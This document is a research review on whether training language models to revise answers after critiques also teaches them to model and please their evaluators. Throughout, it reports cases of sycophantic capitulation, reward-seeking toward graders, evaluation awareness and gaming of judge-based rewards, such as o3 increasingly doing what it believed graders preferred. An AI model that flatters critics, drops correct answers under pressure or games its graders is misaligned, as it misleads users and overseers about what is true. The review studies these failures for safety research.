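# Does training language models to use critiques also teach them to model their evaluators?

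## What using a critique and modelling an evaluator mean

A language model often revises its answer after a person or a second model comments on it. The comment is a *critique*, and whoever writes it is the *critic*. Developers now train models to use critiques well, since a model that uses corrections well saves its users a lot of work. After this training, a model may write better revisions because it has become better at finding its own errors, or because it has become better at working out what its critics want.

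An exchange in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell using a critique from modelling an evaluator. The Google DeepMind researchers had trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics conversations with a teacher, a second model that could see the reference solution. After the trained model made two wrong attempts at a hard differential equation, the teacher told it that a term, −2y, did not belong in its equation for the region near the left boundary. In its reasoning, the model looked the equation over and wrote that it "seems correct based on my previous analysis". It then tried a different scaling, let the small parameter go to zero, and found that the term dropped out. It wrote "The user was right" and changed its answer.

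The most obvious explanation for the change is that the model redid the algebra and found the mistake. It may instead have learned that an objection means an error, because the teacher in this training spoke only after an automatic check had rejected an answer, so the model never met an objection to a right answer there. It may also have learned that agreement is well received, or it may have taken the dialogue for a training exercise in which it was expected to change something after a hint. The written algebra favours the first explanation only somewhat, since a solver who already knows where a derivation must end can often find a way to get there. The written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without stating them.

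*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user doubts the answer and asks whether the model is sure, it apologises and switches to India. This is *capitulation*, which means dropping a right answer after an objection that gives no good reason. The opposite case, changing a wrong answer to a right one after a critique, is *justified revision*. Both terms describe how the answer changed, not why. The model may have switched to India because it took the user's doubt as strong evidence, or because agreeing was easier than disagreeing, and the transcript doesn't show which. Only the second explanation fits the usual meaning of *sycophancy*, which is favouring what someone appears to want over what is true or asked for.

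### How models get their scores

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has had only this training. Given the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with fragments of legislation and calendar trivia. Three further kinds of training turn a model like this into an assistant.

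*Supervised fine-tuning* keeps the same prediction task but uses selected pairs of prompts and good responses. The model learns to imitate the responses, and if the assistant in them apologises whenever a user objects, the model can learn to do that too.

In *preference training*, people, or models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers usually fit a *reward model* to these choices, which gives any answer a single score, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. The choices reflect the tastes of whoever made them as well as their judgement. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 such comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which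 answer people chose, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is the method that does the work once a score exists. The model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In its simplest form the change to the model's parameters θ follows

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, the gradient ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability, and A is how far the answer's score lies above the average. The score need not come from human preferences. In mathematics and programming it often comes from an answer key or a suite of tests.

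A *grader* is whatever assigns the score. A *judge* is a grader that is a language model and scores or accepts answers. *Evaluator* covers critics, judges and graders. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) takes its training reward entirely from judges. One or more models estimate the probability that an answer meets criteria written as plain questions, and those probabilities become the reward. The method performed nearly as well as training with known correct answers. The paper also warns that a model may learn to satisfy the evaluator without solving the task.

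That risk follows from the formula, in which A records that an answer scored well but not why. Højmark and colleagues conclude that a model pursuing the grader's judgement and a model pursuing the developer's intention behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. It therefore matters whether the critic also influences the score. In the DeepMind training, the teacher commented but an automatic check determined the reward, so pleasing the teacher did not directly increase the reward, as it would if the same judge both commented and scored.

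### Four things that are easily run together

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finishes a piece of work and is told, "No, that's wrong. Redo it." Bui notes that the user may have found a real bug, changed a requirement or misread a correct result. In one case Bui illustrates, the agent's code passed all 153 tests, the user complained without naming a failing case, and the agent rewrote the code and broke three tests. At least four separate things could affect how an agent responds to such a message.

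**Estimating how reliable the critic is.** An agent might know only how often this reviewer's objections prove correct. It reopens the code if the reviewer has a good record and leaves it alone if the record is bad. It cannot predict the next comment, gains nothing from the reviewer's goodwill, and has no view on whether the session is a test. Models do respond to reliability. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four frontier models on multiple-choice questions they had already answered correctly, adding a claim in favour of a wrong option and a statement of how often the claim's source had been right before. The models adopted the wrong option more often when the stated accuracy was higher.

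**Predicting what the critic will say.** Another agent could write the reviewer's comment in advance ("too many nested loops again") but give it no weight. It can predict that the reviewer will object to nested loops without knowing whether they are a mistake. Klissarov and colleagues trained this ability to predict critiques directly in one version of their method, where the model learned to produce the teacher's critiques as well as its own answers.

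**Wanting the critic's approval.** "Wanting" is shorthand here for behaviour in which the output moves towards what the critic would like because the critic would like it. An agent can want approval without being good at predicting what the critic likes. For example, it could apologise to every reviewer, including those who find apologies annoying. The related term *reward-seeking* means letting behaviour depend on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeker can be wrong about what the grader rewards, or about whether a grader is present at all.

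People most often confuse approval with reliability, and Shapira and colleagues tried to separate them. They told models that only factual correctness counted, and that either the user would see the answer or only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. This is fair evidence that the models were not calculating how to win the user's approval, at least on short factual questions. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreement that earlier training had rewarded, since a habit could persist even when the user would not see the answer.

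**Evaluation awareness** is an agent's recognition that a task looks like a test, whether or not this changes what the agent does. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models mention it in their reasoning at a very low rate, and treats that rate as a lower bound because a model can be aware without writing so. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term in a stronger sense, for behaviour that depends on cues correlated with evaluation. It adds that this dependence may be mere fragility or may serve a purpose, and that behaviour during the evaluation cannot show which. *Metagaming*, or reasoning about grading that lies outside the story of the task, often draws on the recognition that a test is under way.

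Researchers have begun to score some of these separately. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a user claims to be one of the model's graders. A judge then reads the model's private reasoning and records whether it mentions that claim, whether it gives the grader as a reason to comply, and whether it suspects a test. The reasoning can show any combination of the three, or none. An auditor who counted every mention of a grader as approval-seeking would miss the difference between the first two.

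### What an objection is worth

Of the four, only an estimate of reliability is indispensable to a model. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and a critic objects to 90% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, the critic objects to 36 wrong ones and 12 right ones, so an answer it objects to is wrong with probability 36/48 = 0.75. Assume that revising a right answer always makes it wrong, as it does when revising means giving a different final answer. A model that revises after every objection then loses 12 right answers, so its accuracy improves if it corrects more than a third of the 36 wrong ones.

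If the critic instead objects to 50% of right answers, the probability that an answer it objects to is wrong falls to 0.36/0.66 = 0.545, and the repair rate must exceed 30/36, or 0.83, for revision to raise accuracy. For a model that repairs half of its wrong answers, revising after every objection raises accuracy from 60% to 66% with the first critic and lowers it to 48% with the second, even though both critics could word their objections identically.

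| Right answers the critic objects to | Chance the answer is wrong after an objection | Repair rate needed for revising to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | any above zero |
| 20% | 0.75 | above 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.545 | above 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.40 | none is high enough |

The top row describes the DeepMind training, where the teacher never objected to a right answer. A model trained this way and then given critiques from the critic in the third row would revise its answers far too readily, even if it had not learned to please anyone.

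*Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves that in general, ignoring the compute used, another revision is worthwhile when (1 − A)p > Aq, where A is now the probability that the current answer is right, p the chance that revising repairs a wrong answer, and q the chance that it spoils a right one. The model's own accuracy matters as much as the critic's. If the model in the example were right 90% of the time, the first critic would object to 9 wrong answers and 18 right ones in every hundred, and even repairing all the wrong ones would not make up for the right ones spoiled. As a model improves, it should defer to the same critic less often.

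Measured values of p and q vary a good deal. In *SEPAL* (2026), a study of language models working in teams, one round with a critic turned 6.50% of all answers from wrong to right and 3.19% from right to wrong, a net gain. Critiques without content do worse. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges break correct answers and do not repair wrong ones, which puts p near zero and means that revising lowers accuracy with almost any critic. Even a good critic does not guarantee that the model will repair its errors, so *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) measures the reviewer's precision (the 0.75 of the example) separately from the share of rightly criticised answers that the model then repairs. Giving reasons in a critique helps because the model can check them, which should raise p and lower q.

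The figure of 0.75 follows from the critic's record by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Shapira and colleagues use the rule to judge when a change of answer is warranted, but do not assume that models follow it. *BASIL* (2025) uses the same idea to measure sycophancy, separating the shift that a user's statement would justify from the shift that it would not.

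Using critiques well therefore requires some knowledge of the critic. The 90% and the 20% are facts about the critic, and a model that has learned them is doing a limited kind of *evaluator modelling*, which means predicting what an evaluator will say or reward. This is harmless and necessary. The open question is whether training also teaches the model the critic's tastes, such as a liking for long answers or shows of contrition, and the circumstances in which grading happens. A model can use such knowledge to raise its score without improving its answer.

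### Rival explanations

One hypothesis is that critique training teaches language models to model their evaluators. A model that practises on thousands of critiques has many opportunities to learn how critics think, and it has an incentive to do so when a critic's opinion affects the reward. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy. If the hypothesis is right, a critique-trained model should predict a particular judge's preferences better than a similar model trained without critiques, by more than its better grasp of the subject would explain.

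Another possibility is that critique training teaches a model only to find errors. When an automatic check decides the reward and the critic knows the solution, the model can best predict what the critic will say by finding the mistake. The critic's tastes would then be noise for the model to ignore. Training should therefore improve self-correction without changing what the model knows about judges.

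The remaining hypothesis is that both abilities improve with general capability or with RL of any kind, and that critique training has little effect. Højmark and colleagues give this some support. They followed OpenAI's o3 through RL aimed at capabilities and found that, on some tasks, it increasingly did what it believed the grader preferred. They measured this with the *grader gap*, the change in a model's behaviour when it is taught opposite beliefs about what the grader prefers. They do not present that run as critique training.

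Some apparent effects of critiques may come from earlier training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that pretrained models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. These models largely kept their answers under a bare objection, and capitulation in conversation appeared only with later training. Sensitivity to a source's credibility and readiness to give way therefore seem to arise at different stages of training, and a critique-trained model may have acquired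 both before it saw any critiques.

Each of these hypotheses can be partly true, and how much each contributes probably depends on whether a judge or an automatic check gives the reward. One could separate them by training two copies of the same model with the same amount of RL on the same problems, giving critiques to only one, and then testing what each has learned about its evaluators. Klissarov and colleagues came close to this experiment. They trained a comparison model with RL on single attempts, but they compared the two models on how well they solved problems and played games. No published study appears to have tested such a pair for evaluator modelling, so the existing evidence is indirect.

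## How models are trained to use critiques

Developers train language models on critiques mainly because the models often fail to use good criticism. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models fall short. A solver model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and (where one existed) a full worked solution, explained the mistake. A filter masked the correct answer if it appeared in the explanation. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds. Accuracy rose for two to four rounds and then leveled off. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems for school students, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 percentage points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback.

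Most of the remaining failures occurred despite good feedback. Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. In 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark and the version, it judged that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model had not used it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong. The cause is still unknown; the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps did not explain the failures. A model that fails in this way may accept that it was wrong but still be unable to find the right answer.

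Klissarov and colleagues found much the same with GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on four sets of hard problems in mathematics, abstract puzzles, programming and general reasoning. The models still failed to solve many problems after several rounds of feedback from a teacher that knew the solution. GPT-5 improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro even on HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied mathematics problems on which the two started with almost the same accuracy. Using feedback therefore seems to be at least partly a separate skill from solving problems.

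Models use critiques more successfully on everyday requests. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that models made with and without a user's comment. On naturalistic data, the larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, while the smaller model resolved it in 53% with the comment and 26% without it. Revisions were scored on whether they resolved the issue the user raised, so models got no credit for rejecting a mistaken complaint.

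### Practice with a teacher that knows the answer

Klissarov and colleagues call their method RL with Language Feedback. It turns ordinary problems with checkable answers into conversations, which run as follows:

1. The model in training, the *student*, reads a problem and answers it.
2. An automatic check compares the answer with the known one. If it is right, the conversation ends with a reward of 1.
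3. If it is wrong, the teacher reads the conversation alongside the reference solution, or the results of hidden tests if the task is code, and comments on the error. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the answer.
4. The student tries again, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed number of turns. If no attempt is right, the reward is 0.
5. RL makes the student's side of the successful conversations more likely.

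The teacher can be a copy of the student rather than a stronger model, because the reference solution is what makes its comments useful.

*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, formally describes the conversation as having a hidden part, the teacher's private knowledge. The student does better the more of this knowledge it draws out, so the reward gives it a reason to learn what this teacher knows and how the teacher gives hints, but not what the teacher likes, unless flattery happens to produce a more revealing hint. Klissarov and colleagues searched the teachers' comments for leaked solutions, using text matching and a judge, and found them in 0.3% of cases. The models they checked were off-the-shelf and had not been through training that rewards good hints.

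Cook and colleagues also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on successful dialogues and found that RL taught models to use feedback much better. Their student models trained only on complete problem statements, but they also coped better when a task arrived piece by piece over several turns, and made fewer premature attempts at an answer. To get the students to ask more questions, the researchers added a preliminary stage that replaced some wrong answers with a useful question, most often early in the conversation. The student model wrote those questions itself after seeing the teacher's private solution. This stage deliberately teaches the model to treat the other party as a source of information, which differs from treating it as someone to please.

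In one sample dialogue from Klissarov and colleagues' paper, a teacher objected to the untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer to a differential equation. The model's reasoning included "I should stick with my answer", and it repeated the answer. After a second objection, it repeated the answer without any reasoning. The trained model changed its answer after each comment, giving a second wrong answer and then the right one. Klissarov and colleagues call this greater *in-context plasticity*, a greater readiness to change in response to new information within a conversation. A model that had merely become more likely to change its answers would produce similar dialogues.

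### What carries over to other tasks

The training also helped outside mathematics, which suggests that the students learned more than their mathematics teacher's habits. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics and tested it with a teacher on ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles), Codeforces (competitive programming) and Linguini (linguistic puzzles). It averaged 38.86, compared with 31.93 for the untrained model. A copy trained with RL on single attempts did no better than the untrained model, averaging 31.86. About two thirds of the gain came from Linguini, where the score rose from 42.35 to 56. The scores on the other two rose by 3 and 4 points.

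They also ran ten tasks in which no teacher took part and the model simply acted over many turns.

| Task | Untrained | Single-turn RL | RL with Language Feedback | Gain over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Connect Wall | 53.00 | 44.75 | 72.00 | +19.00 |
| Maze Navigation | 75.00 | 78.35 | 87.50 | +12.50 |
| Circuit Decoding | 17.92 | 31.85 | 26.42 | +8.50 |
| Twenty Questions | 91.75 | 91.60 | 95.50 | +3.75 |
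| Eliciting User Preferences | 29.32 | 27.40 | 32.50 | +3.18 |
| Wordle | 56.72 | 57.42 | 59.03 | +2.31 |
| Poker | 36.82 | 36.95 | 38.71 | +1.89 |
| Movie Recommendations | 69.34 | 68.22 | 69.61 | +0.27 |
| Word Chaining | 36.50 | 34.68 | 35.50 | −1.00 |
| Aider Polyglot code editing | 21.33 | 12.15 | 18.67 | −2.66 |

The critique-trained model came first on seven of the ten tasks. Its reported average was 51.65, compared with 46.54 for single-turn RL and 46.92 for the untrained model. These averages are almost two points lower than the means calculated from the ten scores (53.5, 48.3 and 48.8), but the gaps between the models are hardly different. Three tasks (the Only Connect Wall, the mazes and the circuits) account for more than four fifths of the net gain over the untrained model, and none of them involves another person's opinions.

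Eliciting User Preferences is the task that comes closest to modelling another party. The critique-trained model scored 32.50 on it, the untrained model 29.32 and the single-turn model 27.40. One would expect this order if critique training taught models to work out what people want, but the paper doesn't report error bars or the number of training runs for these scores. If the score were a plain percentage of correct items, the 3.2-point lead over the untrained model would need about 1,700 items per model to reach two standard errors. On Movie Recommendations, the other task about a person's tastes, the lead was 0.27. Even a solid gain on Eliciting User Preferences would show better questioning of users but would be little evidence of knowledge of graders, because the task is about a user's preferences.

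Single-turn RL is also an imperfect control, because the two trained models differ both in whether they saw critiques and in whether they practised long interactions. A model that had practised retrying after being told only that its answer was wrong might have improved at mazes and Wordle too.

### Learning to write the teacher's critiques

In a variant of their method, Klissarov and colleagues trained the model on the whole dialogue, the teacher's turns included. The teacher had written each critique with the reference solution in view, but the model had to predict it from the problem and the failed attempt alone. If x is the problem, y the attempt, k the teacher's private solution and c the critique, the best possible prediction is

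p(c | x, y) = Σₖ p(k | x, y) · p(c | x, y, k).

The first factor is the model's estimate of the right solution. The second is its estimate of what this particular teacher would say about the attempt, given that solution. Improving either estimate can lower the model's prediction error, so training encourages it to learn both the mathematics and how the teacher critiques attempts.

This is evaluator modelling by design, but the evaluator is unusual. The teacher knows the solution and comments on checkable problems, so its critiques differ mostly in the error they describe. The model probably also learns the teacher's stock phrases and preferred order of points, but these are easy to learn and offer no further improvement once learned. The training doesn't establish whether the model can then predict a different critic, or a judge with tastes of its own.

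At test time the model criticised its own attempts without seeing any solution. It became much better at correcting itself, and surprisingly even outperformed the model with a teacher that could see the solution. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that learning from an outside critic prevents a model from repeatedly endorsing its own mistakes. But the teacher critiqued only wrong answers, so the model never learned to write an approving critique and might object to right answers. A test of this would have to check how often self-criticism changes right answers to wrong ones, as well as how often it corrects wrong ones.

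The idea of predicting feedback is older than these models. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) traces it to dialogue systems of 2016, which learned to predict a teacher's response to their answers and became better at answering as a result. The most detailed recent treatment comes from Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. One of their two methods, *feedback modelling*, adds a second term to the RL objective:

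maximise J(π) − λ · E[−log π(c | x, y)].

J is the expected reward, the second term is the model's error in predicting the critique c, and λ sets how much that error counts. Song and colleagues say the aim is to "explicitly model the feedback provider". Their critic, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, had no reference solution, so the prediction target was the critic's output, including any mistakes.

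Such training could teach a model both to predict critiques and to seek favourable ones, but these effects come from different terms in the objective. The prediction term treats the answer y as fixed, so it trains the model to foresee a harsh comment but not to write answers that earn kinder ones. Any pressure to please must therefore come from the reward term. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) makes the same point about agents that learn to predict error messages, where the objective teaches "what follows an action, rather than labeling the action as desirable".

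But both terms train the same network, and Song and colleagues argue that this is why the method works. When a model solves few problems, a reward for right answers provides little information. Their learner, Llama 3.1 8B, initially scored 5.8% on Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, so only about one attempt in 17 received a reward. Every failed attempt still receives a detailed critique, and they show in a simplified mathematical model that predicting it develops internal features that the reward alone would barely change. The learner reached 88.0% on the puzzle, compared with 37.3% using ordinary RL. The gain was smaller on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where its score rose from 52.6% to 56.7%. If what a model learns from predicting critiques can improve its answers, what it learns about the critic's preferences could also affect them wherever that increases the reward.

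Song and colleagues also let the model criticise itself for up to five rounds. On mathematics, rewarding it for self-critiques that led to right answers worked about as well as RL without any training in self-criticism. Also training it to predict an outside critic's words clearly improved results, mostly within a few rounds, so the critic apparently supplied something that the reward did not.

### Training the first answer

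Users mostly want a good answer at the first attempt, so several methods use critiques during training to improve answers that the model will later give without any critique. The most direct is Song and colleagues' other method, *self-distillation*, in which the model answers, reads a critique and revises. Training then applies the RL rule from the previous section to the revised answer, as if the model had produced it from the question alone. The advantage A is the revised answer's score minus the average score of the first attempts. If training subtracted the average score of the revised answers instead, the model would often learn nothing. For example, if 95% of revisions are right and the model makes eight at a time, all eight are right about two thirds of the time, and every advantage is then zero.

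The revision prompt also tells the model not to mention the critique or the revision process. A model trained this way may therefore give answers that a critic heavily influenced, with no trace of that influence in the text. An auditor who searches outputs for mentions of critics could miss it.

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Critique-GRPO, a method that uses critiques only when all of the model's first attempts at a question fail. The model then revises each attempt using a critique. Training keeps a few of the revisions, choosing correct ones first, and pools them with the original attempts. It rewards responses that score above the pool's average, with extra weight on correct wording that the model would rarely have produced on its own. Here too, the model learns to give the revision as an answer to the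 question alone, without the critique, and never learns to predict the critique.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the average over eight benchmarks rose from 41.18 with standard RL to 47.08, but the critiques account for only part of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues added the changes one at a time, loosening a constraint on how far the model could drift raised the average by 1.5 points, adding critiques by 0.6, choosing better revisions by 0.7, and giving extra weight to unfamiliar wording by 3.1. The last two changes depend on having revisions to work with. The choice of critic made little difference: three different critics gave averages between 46.79 and 47.98, and on the larger Qwen3-8B the model's own critiques did almost as well as the best outside ones (68.13 against 68.26). This is evidence against the idea that the improvement comes from learning about a particular critic.

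*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents On-Policy Critique Distillation, which starts from the opposite problem, a critic that is weaker than the model it criticises. One round of criticism from Phi-4-mini raised the much larger Phi-4's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 61.61% to 72.11%. On difficult science questions, accuracy in single attempts rose by only about 1.5 points. Reusing critiques that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one removed the benefit on these questions. Phi-4 then answered 83.33% of them correctly at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 83.84% without any critique.

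Jin and colleagues therefore filter the critiques before training. They keep a critique if the strong model's revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness. The model then processes its original answer twice, once with the critique in view and once without, and training moves its word-by-word predictions without the critique towards those it made with it. The model is never trained to predict the critique itself, and the critic assigns no scores. On IFEval, the average over eight samples rose from 61.60% to as much as 68.74%. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.22% to 42.67% after six rounds of training but fell back to 39.26% by the tenth, so that gain is fragile. The filter also requires a way to check whether the revised answer is correct, which a developer who has to rely on weak critics may not have.

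The evidence suggests that, at least on problems with checkable answers, models trained with these methods learn mostly from what a critique says, and not simply that any criticism means "change something". When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, self-distillation did worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a model on questions it still failed after RL. It solved 7% of them when told only that its solution was wrong, and 55% when given step-by-step critiques, although only 60% of those critiques were valid. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) split critiques into two parts. A quotation of the faulty passage helped the model locate the error, but it was the stated reason that shifted its predictions towards correcting it.

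### Where pleasing the critic pays

The methods differ most in who controls the reward.

| Method | What training rewards | Does the model learn to predict the critic's words? | Can pleasing the critic pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL with Language Feedback | A right answer, checked automatically | Only in the variant | Only by drawing out a better hint |
| RL from Text Feedback, self-distillation | A right answer; in creative writing, a judge's score | No | In creative writing, if judge and critic share tastes |
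| RL from Text Feedback, feedback modelling | The same | Yes | The same |
| Critique-GRPO with an answer key | A match with the known answer | No | No |
| Critique-GRPO with a model as critic | The critic's own verdict | No | Yes |
| On-Policy Critique Distillation | No reward; the model imitates its own critique-informed predictions | No | No |

In the version of Critique-GRPO that uses a model as critic, each critique ends with a verdict that sets the reward. If the critic accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces whatever made the answer convincing. But this version scored highest on benchmarks graded against known answers, so the model can't have learned mainly to fool its critic. It may still have learned some of the critic's blind spots, which accuracy scores wouldn't show.

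For creative writing, which has no answer key, Song and colleagues trained on a judge's scores. Self-distillation raised the model's score from 4.20 to 8.80 out of 10 on LitBench, the story-writing set used for training, but only from 5.71 to 6.71 on WritingBench, which covers many other kinds of writing and has its own rubrics. A comparison method that rewrote the prompt without changing the model reached 8.25 on LitBench but fell to 5.30 on WritingBench. Part of these gains was clearly specific to the training set-up. That part could reflect a judge's taste or simply skill at stories, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell which.

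A small change to the DeepMind training could introduce similar pressure. Cook and colleagues mention, but leave to future work, having the teacher also judge the student's progress at each turn and give extra rewards. The student would then be rewarded for impressing the teacher even when its final answer was wrong.

Klissarov and colleagues ask whether greater adaptability could "incentivize undesirable behaviors, such as sycophancy". Their training includes no mistaken objections, and that lack could teach a model to give way too readily. Critique-GRPO with an answer key also criticises only wrong answers, and Jin and colleagues filter out critiques that lead the model astray. A model can complete any of these kinds of training without ever being rewarded for rejecting a mistaken objection. Song and colleagues also normally end a conversation at the first right answer, but they let it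 continue in their experiments on self-criticism. Their critic has no reference solution, so it could then wrongly object to a right answer, and a model that kept its answer would still be rewarded.

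## How much models defer to critics before critique training

A model that defers too easily after critique training may have done so before it. Most models have by then already been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and often RL, any of which can change how they respond to disagreement. Research on these earlier stages shows how much deference an auditor should expect in a model without critique training, though it can't show what critique training adds.

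Researchers have disagreed about where deference comes from. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions and that preference training made little difference. A year later, Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to people's preference for agreeable answers.

### Firmness, push and flips

Yao and colleagues looked for the origin of this deference by testing 13 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints all had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each lineage ran from the base model, which has only been pretrained, to the released assistant. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 also had public checkpoints in between.

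Every checkpoint answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and a set from Sharma and colleagues' work. It then saw each question again with an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Forty versions of the sentence varied who was speaking, how reliable they were and how strongly they put it. Yao and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave each option, which yields two measures:

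firmness = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer), without the claim

push = firmness − the same difference with the claim present

A *flip* occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's first choice. This requires a push at least as large as the firmness.

Suppose a model gives the right answer, C, a probability of 0.80 and gives B 0.10. Its firmness against B is ln 8, or 2.08. After the user suggests B, the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.30. Firmness falls to ln 2, or 0.69, so the push is 1.39, but the model still answers C. A second model starts with 0.50 on C and 0.25 on B, a firmness of 0.69. The same push makes B twice as likely as C, so this model switches its answer to B. The suggestion moved both models equally, but a count of changed answers would show only the second as sycophantic.

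Post-training made the models about two to twenty times firmer, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. The released models therefore flipped less often than their base models when a claim came with the question, even though the claims influenced them no less. A firmer model also needs a stronger critique to correct its wrong answers.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, independently made the same split in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They too found that instruction tuning, their term for all training after the base stage, works mainly by raising firmness. Overall, small models could become easier to sway after instruction tuning, while large ones usually became harder to sway. A baseline from a small model may therefore be misleading about whether instruction tuning makes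 a large model easier or harder to sway.

### What base models know about who is speaking

Base models already defer more to credible sources. A professor's claim moved them further than one from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues picked ten pairs of sentences, some differing in speaker and others in strength of wording, and compared their effects in every lineage and dataset. The base model and its released descendant ranked the two sentences in the same order in 196 of 200 cases.

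The ranking is crude, though, partly because much of the push came from simply mentioning an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, the professor added about one unit to the push from a bare mention, which multiplies the odds by 2.7, and the unreliable stranger added roughly nothing. No claim pushed any of the 13 checkpoints away from the option it named, even though a source that is almost always wrong gives a reason to avoid that option. Only later training taught the models to give such a source less weight than a bare mention. In the Qwen2.5 assistants, this difference was tiny at 7 billion parameters and about four units at 14 billion and above.

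Base models therefore have a rudimentary way of estimating how reliable a speaker is. If a critique-trained model gives more weight to an expert's critique than to a stranger's, pretraining is enough to explain the difference.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results for base models. The researchers added misleading cues to multiple-choice prompts, such as a suggested answer or a fake earlier reply from the assistant, and compared the base and released versions of five models. In four families, the base model flipped its answer on only 0.2% to 3.9% as many questions as the released one. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 11 questions, and the released version flipped on about 5,950.

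Firmness cannot explain this result, since base models are less firm and should flip more easily. The chat format is also an unlikely cause, because Yao and colleagues tested every checkpoint with and without it and found the effect of claims either way. Gupta and colleagues compared numbers of flips, so a base model that answered fewer of the plain questions correctly had fewer chances to flip, but that could hardly produce a 500-fold difference. The conflict over flips is unresolved, but the two studies are closer on what base models represent internally. Gupta and colleagues found a weak internal trace of the cues, which was clearest when the cue was a suggested answer.

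The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, whose base version flipped about one and a half times as often as its released version. Its developers used earlier assistant models to filter and write some of its pretraining data, and Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible cause. Zhang and colleagues used a model of this family and size for their critique training, so even a base model may already have an assistant's habits when that training starts.

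### Objections after the model has answered

In Yao and colleagues' second test, the user objected after the model had answered, which is when a critic normally speaks. When a model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The researchers sorted the answers into fifths by firmness. Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models gave up at most 20% of their right answers in any fifth, and Qwen2.5 gave up more than 20% only in its two least firm fifths. OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter, so its results could not be counted.

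Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned more of its answers when criticized than its base model did. The released models abandoned over half of their least firm answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct abandoned nearly all of them. Even among the firmest fifth of their answers, they abandoned between 6% and 52%. The tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning in both lineages with a public checkpoint from that stage.

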